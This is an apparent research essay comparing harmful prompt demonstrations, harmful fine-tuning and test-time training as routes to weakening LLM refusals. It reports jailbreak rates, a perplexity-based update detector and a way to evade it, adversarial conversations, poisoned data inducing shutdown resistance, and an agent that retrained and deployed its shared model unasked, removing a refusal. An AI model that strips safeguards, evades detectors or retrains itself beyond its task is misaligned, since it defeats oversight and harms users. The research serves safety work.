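Test-time training changes a model's weights, as fine-tuning does, but the change disappears after the answer, like the effect of a demonstration. According to one theory of in-context learning, a model that reads examples behaves as if a gradient step had changed its weights, and in test-time training a gradient step actually does change them.

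### Why long contexts invite it

A long context window lets a model read a document but doesn't ensure that it will use what it reads. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) point to benchmarks on which models miss evidence well inside their windows. They propose writing information from the prompt into a few of the model's weights, where it can influence every later token. Researchers call weights that change this quickly fast weights, an idea that *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) traces to the 1980s. Another motive is to reduce computation, which in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, a limit that *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) also cites.

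Ouyang and colleagues update one table of weights, W, in selected layers. As the model reads, the system records the activations that enter the table at each position (X) and a target computed from the layer's state one position later (Y). It then finds the change ΔW that minimises

‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

The first term rewards a table that predicts the next state, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises large changes. This problem has an exact solution, so the system computes the update directly instead of taking repeated gradient steps. It uses at most 8,192 tokens of the prompt to compute the update and restores W after each answer.

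On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 55.8 to 59.7 and Qwen3 4B's from 81.9 to 86.0, over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Both models first needed extra training to use the updates. On real documents from LongBench v2, Llama's score rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, which is only 12 more correct answers out of 215. Guessing would score about 25%.

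Performance depends heavily on the details of the update. A simpler version that left out one rescaling step cut Llama's RULER average to 12.6. The experiments couldn't show how such updates affect refusals because they used models without safety training.

### Five examples in the prompt, or five steps of training

Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 50 harmful requests, with ten answers to each. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer. All the updates used LoRA.

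| Model | No update | Trained on the request alone | Five harmful examples in the prompt | Five training steps on five harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 34% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 8% | 42% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 0% | 94% |
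| Average | 4% | 17% | 11% | 95% |

The rise from 4% to 17% came from training on the plain request, with no harmful answer and no disguise. But the 17% is the average of each model's highest result over four lengths of training, from one step to ten. When all seven models were trained for the same number of steps, the average was between 6% and 13%. A provider would probably fix the number of steps, so the lower figures better indicate what its users would see.

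The rate of harmful answers didn't rise steadily with more steps, either. Qwen2.5 7B gave a harmful answer to 38% of requests after one step but 4% after five. The rate barely changed for the two largest models, though Antonelli and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for them.

The last two columns are the most direct comparison of in-context learning and weight updates on harmful material. Five demonstrations had no effect on five of the seven models, much as five had no effect on Claude 2.0 in 2024. Five training steps on five examples overcame most refusals in every model. These demonstrations were far fewer and much shorter than those in many-shot jailbreaking, so the comparison doesn't show that prompts are weak in general.

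Large models needed more training than small ones. After two steps on the harmful examples, Llama 3 70B was at 28% and Qwen3 32B at 8%. A strict limit on the number of steps might therefore partly protect large models, but it would do little for small ones.

Antonelli and colleagues also trained four of the smaller models on examples from a single category of harm and tested them on others. Almost every pairing gave a rate above 85%. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, demonstrations about discrimination alone did not carry over to deception. This difference is some evidence against a shared mechanism, but the studies used different models and examples, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same material.

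No company offered test-time training as a service when Antonelli and colleagues did this work, so they used Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service. Training there on the request alone had no effect. After ten steps of training with harmful examples, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B gave at least one harmful answer to every request. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B had resisted harmful demonstrations in a prompt.

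### Broken answers that look harmful

Training on a handful of examples can make a model overfit, meaning it reproduces the training text instead of learning anything general from it. Some of the updated models agreed to help and then repeated themselves or wrote gibberish. Such answers are useless to an attacker, but an automatic judge may classify them as harmful because they begin by agreeing.

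To measure the problem, Antonelli and colleagues took 300 answers that people had already labelled, on which their judge model was right 91% of the time, and added 50 broken answers. The judge wrongly called all 50 harmful, and its overall accuracy fell to 78%. Its failure on every broken answer is a more general finding than the size of the drop, which depends on how many broken answers they added. With 100 of them, accuracy would have fallen to 68%.

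A second judge, which checked only whether an answer had real content, caught all 50. The table counts an answer only if it passed this check and the first judge labeled it harmful, so broken output probably doesn't explain the rates.

It may still affect other measurements. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that updated models simply become more willing to comply. Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless questions fell from 30% to 8% after two steps on harmful examples, which fits that conclusion, but rose to 58% after five steps. Perhaps the judge for that test mistook broken answers for refusals.

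### Comparing the model before and after

A provider could check each update before letting the model answer. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that ignores the training material and looks only at its effect. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the start of a harmful answer. For each pair i, it computes the model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds the answer, before and after the update:

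Dᵢ = perplexity before − perplexity after.

A positive Dᵢ means that the harmful answer has become less surprising. The detector divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation,

d = mean(D) / sd(D),

and raises an alarm if d exceeds a threshold set for each model, between 0.56 and 0.91 in the tests. On four models, it caught every update made with harmful examples and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. The tests didn't cover training on the request alone, so the detector might miss the milder damage that this causes.

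Someone who learned or guessed the private questions, or who designed an update with the detector in mind, could probably avoid an alarm. Antonelli and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and left such attacks for later work.

The formula has another weakness, which someone could exploit without knowing anything about the detector. Suppose an update greatly lowers the model's surprise at one of the 100 harmful answers and leaves the other 99 unchanged. Then d is 0.1 however large the drop is, because a larger drop raises the standard deviation in proportion to the average. The detector can therefore register only damage that spreads across many subjects.

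### Updates that last for a conversation

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat system that trains on each message from the user and keeps the changes until the conversation ends. They tested four open-weight models, and copies with fixed weights, on the same 100 adversarial conversations, each ending in a harmful request. The updates raised the rate of harmful final answers by 13 percentage points on average. When the models answered the final request ten times, the updates raised the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer by 22 percentage points.

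To test whether any update would do this, they kept the conversations the same and changed what the models trained on. The table averages the four models' results over ten tries.

| Training text | At least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| The user's own messages | 66.0% |
| Harmful messages on another topic | 48.3% |
| Harmless text on the same topic | 43.5% |
| Harmless text on another topic | 43.5% |

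Training on harmless text made no difference on average. This casts doubt on Antonelli and colleagues' claim that test-time training alone is enough to erode safety. In their mildest test, the model still trained on the words of a harmful request, and those words may have caused the erosion.

The effect was also narrow. When Feng and colleagues gave the updated Qwen3 8B the final request without the conversation before it, the model answered 8% of requests that had followed the conversations used to update it and 2% of other requests, compared with 1% before any update. Training on a user's messages seems to generalize much less than training on harmful answers.

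The detector can't pick up that kind of change. On Qwen3 8B, it flagged none of the 100 adversarial conversations, although 73 had succeeded. Running it after every message didn't help, because it then flagged 80% of the adversarial conversations and 81% of harmless ones.

Qwen3Guard, a filter model that screens the messages themselves, flagged all 100 conversations before the final request, but the result doesn't include a false-alarm rate for harmless conversations. Messages that hide their purpose might get past such a filter. But in two other sets of conversations that avoided openly harmful messages until the end, the weight updates gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

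### Updates that never go away

If a system restores its weights after each answer, any damage from an update affects only that answer. If it kept its updates between requests, small changes could add up. Suppose each day's updates raised the odds of a harmful answer by 1%. One day's change would be too small for a test to detect, but after 500 days the odds would be about 145 times higher. If everyone shared the updated model, one user's messages could also affect other users' answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning from users' follow-up messages, and warns that people could steer such a system towards unsafe behaviour over time.

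Some forms of training may reinforce what a model already tends to do. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times and training rewards the most common answer. Khattar and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this strengthened models' existing tendencies on harmful prompts. Models that usually refused did so more often after training, while one that had given harmful answers to 78% of a set of prompts got worse. The shift towards safety was stronger than the shift towards harm, but it also left models somewhat worse at reasoning.

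Where a system stores its updates affects how far they accumulate. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a model on seven tasks in turn and measured how much its internal activations changed on general mathematics text. When the updates went into a separate memory table, the change reached about 25% after the first task and stayed there. With two forms of LoRA, it kept growing, to 64% and 97%. Wu did not measure refusals, so we can only guess where it is safer to store updates.

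*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that lasting updates also weaken the value of tests done before release, because a model that passed could later lose its safety training by accident or through deliberate interference. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, consider this loss of certification the main drawback of learning after release. They work with models whose weights have been rounded to save space, and they limit each update to changes small enough to disappear when the weights are rounded again. They store the update in a separate file and can subtract it to recover the tested model exactly. They don't claim that the original tests apply while the update is in use. In one run, an update that had gone wrong left the model useless even after they forced every weight back within its limits.

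A provider that keeps updates would therefore have to keep testing. A model's answers vary, so a change between two tests may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that first measures this noise. The test covers self-interest, compliance with harmful requests and acceptance of human oversight. It correctly found no difference between two samples from the same model.

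Such tests help only if someone knows that the model has changed. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the security company Irregular describes a coding agent that ran on the same open-weight model as the application it maintained. Irregular reports that when researchers asked the agent to fix the application's wrong answers, it retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, though nobody had told it to train anything. The researchers had given it the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the result. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when the application had an obvious fix. In another demonstration, an agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned, and the change reached every service and agent that used the model.

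## Which of the two is the greater risk, and to whom?

Harmful prompts are the greater risk for a closed model that outsiders can't train, while harmful fine-tuning is the greater risk for a model whose weights are public. A business that fine-tunes on harmless data can also weaken its model's refusals without noticing. Harmless examples in a prompt seem much less likely to do this.

| | Harmful examples in a prompt | Harmful fine-tuning |
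|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Anyone who can send a long prompt, or put text where an agent will read it | Customers of the remaining fine-tuning services, and anyone with the hardware to train an open-weight model |
| Examples needed | Often dozens or hundreds | As few as ten |
| Cost | Small, but due again with every request | Larger at the start, then nothing extra |
| How long it lasts | While the examples stay in the prompt | As long as anyone keeps the tuned model |
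| Users affected | Usually one, or all of an application's users if it attaches the examples to every request | Everyone whose requests go to the tuned model |
| What the provider can inspect | The prompt and the answer | The training file, the tuned model and its answers on a hosted service; nothing once someone has downloaded the weights |
| Undoing it | Remove the examples | Delete or retrain the tuned model; nobody can recall copies of public weights |

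The numbers of examples come from experiments on different models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for fine-tuning and Claude 2.0 for prompts, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful.

### What 256 examples cost

At 250 tokens each, 256 demonstrations take up 64,000 tokens. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million for text cached from an earlier request, and $25 per million training tokens. The demonstrations then add 64 cents to a request at the full rate, or 6.4 cents if they are cached. Fine-tuning on them for three passes uses 192,000 training tokens and costs $4.80.

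| Requests | Prompt, never cached | Prompt, cached after the first request | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.64 | $0.64 | $4.80 |
| 8 | $5.12 | $1.09 | $4.80 |
| 66 | $42.24 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| 1,000 | $640.00 | $64.58 | $4.80 |

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper than prompting at the eighth request without caching, and after the 66th with caching. Ganguli's phrase "simpler and cheaper" therefore fits someone who wants a few harmful answers from a prompt, but not someone who wants thousands. The comparison also favors prompts because it gives both methods 256 examples. Fine-tuning with five passes through ten examples would cost about 31 cents, less than half the price of one uncached request.

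Actual costs could be higher or lower. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) points out that caching doesn't remove the whole cost of a long prompt, because the model must still attend to all the demonstrations as it answers. On the other hand, hosting several tuned models may cost more than hosting one shared model and varying its prompt. None of these sums would deter a determined attacker, so cost matters mainly for large-scale misuse.

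### Reading the data doesn't reveal its effect

A provider can screen both prompts and training files for harmful examples. But a training file with no harmful content can still make a model less safe, and it is hard to tell which files will.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for such files. The search fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on each candidate file, which held about 150 requests with answers. It kept files that produced a chosen bad behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, but looked like ordinary training data and gave AI auditors little clue to the effect. It found 6,575 such files covering eight behaviours, and many also produced the behaviour in other models.

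The researchers then asked people who work in machine learning to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier model. The search favoured datasets that fool readers, so an ordinary customer's file should be easier to judge. But an attacker could run the same kind of search. Screening a real file is also a much harder task than this test, because the screener has no list of possible side effects to choose from.

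Checking each example separately can also miss data that causes misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on answers appropriate in their own setting and then carried the behaviour into settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% before training to between 29% and 51% afterwards, depending on the model.

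Harmless demonstrations in a prompt, by contrast, made two of Dai and Patel's four models safer and had little or no effect on the other two. A business that puts ordinary customer questions in a prompt probably faces less risk than one that fine-tunes a model on them.

### What deletion and retraining can undo

Removing harmful demonstrations from a prompt ends their effect, unless an agent has already acted on them or copied them into its notes. Returning a fine-tuned hosted model to its original weights is nearly as easy, if someone has noticed the problem.

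Repairing the tuned model is less certain to work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment GPT-4o had learned from insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour can survive such training and reappear when a prompt resembles the bad data, so a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that a repair has worked. In their recipe experiment, misalignment also began to appear on ordinary questions as the share of poisonous recipes grew, more so in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

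### Can a prompt add an ability?

If examples in a prompt could only bring out abilities a model already has, they would be safe to use with a model that has no dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning would then be more worrying, because it could add dangerous abilities the model lacked.

Theory gives this idea some support. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a task with a tiny prior probability can become almost certain, but a task with a prior of zero stays at zero.

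One study tested the limits of prompting on small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a tuned prompt of six vectors made the network's predictions about as good as possible. When half the sequences came from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin, no prompt achieved the best possible predictions, though fine-tuning could.

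The formula for the ideal predictor shows why. After h heads and t tails, its belief about the bias τ is proportional to

τ^h · (1 − τ)^t,

which has a single peak at h/(h + t). Two heads and eight tails put the peak at 0.2. Five of each put it at 0.5, where neither coin lies. No series of flips produces two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, so no ordinary prompt can leave the predictor undecided between just those two coins. The tuned vectors, which aren't limited to real flips, didn't get around this in the experiments either.

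A suppressed harmful answer resembles the single coin, since safety training leaves it with a low but nonzero prior. It is much less clear what would count as a new task for a large language model, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its pretraining covered.

Other theoretical results differ on how much prompting can achieve. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a set of two examples that a one-layer transformer cannot reproduce with a prompt of any length. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) argues that a model can approximate the answers of its fine-tuned version by reading examples from the fine-tuning set. These results can both be true, since the first concerns exact reproduction by a very simple network and the second concerns approximation, but neither establishes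 what a large trained model can do.

### Knowledge that comes back in the prompt

In experiments on missing knowledge, however, a prompt succeeded where extensive fine-tuning struggled. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. The stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models did about as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data, but much worse on questions about biological threats.

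The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

Yet the same models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, and it made the models worse at using the passages. But no combination of defences held up when fine-tuning and supplied passages were used together.

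In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had predicted this weakness with an example. Suppose a developer makes a model forget what a tiger is. A user can still describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason from there. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and then the model could no longer recognise a zebra. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs even if unlearning works perfectly.

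A prompt can therefore add facts for the duration of a request. The risk is smaller when the user has to provide them, because a user who already has the dangerous passage gains less from the model. Search tools increase the risk somewhat, since an agent can find the passage itself, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could usually use the search tool directly in such cases. The questions also tested factual knowledge, and carrying out a dangerous project takes much more than that.

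These results help explain why harmful fine-tuning can work with so few examples. If a model has difficulty learning a subject it doesn't already know from 300 million tokens, ten examples can't have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo much about the many kinds of harm it then helped with. In the best-known attacks, then, prompts and fine-tuning both bring out abilities the model already has. Fine-tuning can also add new abilities, but this matters mainly for attackers with a lot of data.

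### Which kind of learning carries further?

Once a model has learned from bad examples, the danger depends on how widely it applies what it learned. Comparisons on harmless material have produced conflicting results on whether in-context learning or fine-tuning generalises better.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on made-up facts, supplied either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. In one test, the facts were descriptions of fictional celebrities with the name first, and the model had to pick the name that matched a description. It was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it tended to pick names that had appeared as answers in training. In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on simple logical deductions.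 Its advantage was small when the model had to infer many properties of a category from a single fact.

When the researchers had a model write out the reversals and deductions and added them to the training data, fine-tuning matched or beat in-context learning on many of the tests. The limits of fine-tuning therefore depend partly on what the training data spells out, and an attacker could spell out the same kinds of inferences.

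*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on material none had seen before by using artificial languages, in which strings of symbols follow strict grammatical rules. Fine-tuning was better at learning the language in the examples. On related languages with some of the rules changed, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. Fine-tuning generalised better on an ordinary English dataset, however, so how the two methods compare at generalising evidently depends on the task.

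Which method is more accurate also depends on the amount of data. Bertsch and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on sorting short texts into up to 151 categories, using versions of Llama 2 7B. With few examples, in-context learning generally beat LoRA fine-tuning, and its accuracy was still rising at 2,000 examples. Full fine-tuning usually overtook it, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt.

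Fine-tuning can remove refusals with very few harmful examples, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern on harmless tasks. This is likely because the model has to learn to sort texts into 151 categories, whereas to answer a harmful request it mostly has to stop refusing. The results on harmless tasks therefore don't imply that harmful fine-tuning needs a large dataset.

Bertsch and colleagues also suspect that long prompts help mainly by giving the model more examples to look up. When they stopped distant demonstrations from influencing one another but let the final question draw on all of them, accuracy barely fell. This explanation fits a sorting task well but fits many-shot jailbreaking less well, because there a varied set of harmful demonstrations also worked on a topic that the set did not contain.

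### Who should worry about which

One argument that prompts are the greater risk is that any paying customer can send a long prompt to several closed models that outsiders can't train. A longer context window also gives every one of those customers more room for an attack.

This can happen without anyone intending it, as when Vaid's agents copied their teammates' cheats. It can also happen across different prompt layouts. In all four layouts that Liu and colleagues tested on Gemini with a new set of questions, bad answers spread much further when shown as demonstrations than when shown as documents. Two of the layouts were XML and JSONL, which are common formats for storing and exchanging data. But several other models showed no such effect, and a developer who controls the prompt can add a warning or a refusal at the end.

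Fine-tuning is arguably the greater risk because its damage lasts. An attacker needs few examples, and later conversations show no sign of them. After Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, it answered requests that OpenAI had published to show what its safety training could prevent. If a model's weights are public, the developer also can't stop the attack.

Closing a fine-tuning service doesn't remove the risk entirely, because developers train their own models. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model less honest. Such an accident can affect every user of a model, which a bad prompt almost never does.

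These arguments mostly concern different models. Someone without access to a model's weights may have no choice but to paste 256 demonstrations into every request, which someone with the weights has little reason to do. The developer of a closed model should therefore worry first about outsiders' prompts and its own training data. A developer about to publish weights should assume that someone will fine-tune away the refusals, and consider what the model could do without them. For a business that adapts a model to its own work, the most likely problem is that fine-tuning accidentally makes the model less safe, which the business can check for by testing the tuned model on harmful requests.

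The balance between the two risks also changes over time. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that outsiders can reach only by prompting a closed model this year may be available next year in an open model, which they can fine-tune without the provider's filters.

### A fair test of both

The best way to compare in-context learning and fine-tuning would be to give one model the same harmful examples both ways. Antonelli and colleagues came close to doing this, but they used only five short demonstrations, too few to show the effect of a long prompt.

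Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for good behaviour in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They gave examples of helpful answers to models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Three examples in a prompt worked fairly well but not as well as fine-tuning, and adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap. When examples were scarce, prompting was a reasonable substitute for fine-tuning.

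An experiment could compare the harm from the two methods using one open-weight model with safety training and a long context window. Researchers would prompt the model with sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 harmful examples, and fine-tune a separate copy on each set. They would then test every version on the same new requests, some on the topics in the examples and some on others, and on harmless questions to detect any wider misbehaviour. Repeating the experiment with harmless examples of equal length would show how much of the damage came from the harmful content.

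Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison: a precisely defined task, equal resources for both methods, and a measure that means the same thing for both. The last condition rules out relying on the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. In their tests, examples made correct strings more likely but also made slightly incorrect ones more likely, so a better score didn't prove that a model had learned the language. They checked instead whether the model preferred correct strings to incorrect ones. The equivalent for safety would be

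log P(harmful answer | request) − log P(refusal | request),

measured with the demonstrations in the prompt for one method and with the tuned weights for the other. The researchers would still have to sample complete answers, to make sure that they were coherent and actually harmful.

Equal resources are harder to define. Ghosh and colleagues gave each method the same data and compared the best result from each. In a comparison of harm, an attacker would choose the training settings that do the most damage, while an honest customer would choose those that teach the task best, so the experiment should report results under both choices.

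Evaluations should measure useful learning as well as harm. One method, used by Dai and Patel, is to start every demonstrated answer with the same harmless phrase and check whether the model adopts it. Some models copied the phrase while still refusing, and others complied without copying it, so either kind of learning can occur without the other.

Suppose fine-tuning on ten examples did as much harm as putting 100 demonstrations in the prompt. If it also taught the harmless phrase as well as 100 demonstrations did, fine-tuning would simply produce more of the same learning per example, and a provider could limit the harm only by limiting the benefit. If it taught the phrase no better than ten demonstrations did, fine-tuning would be unusually destructive to safety training, and a provider might be able to prevent much of the damage while still letting customers teach the model most of what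 they want.
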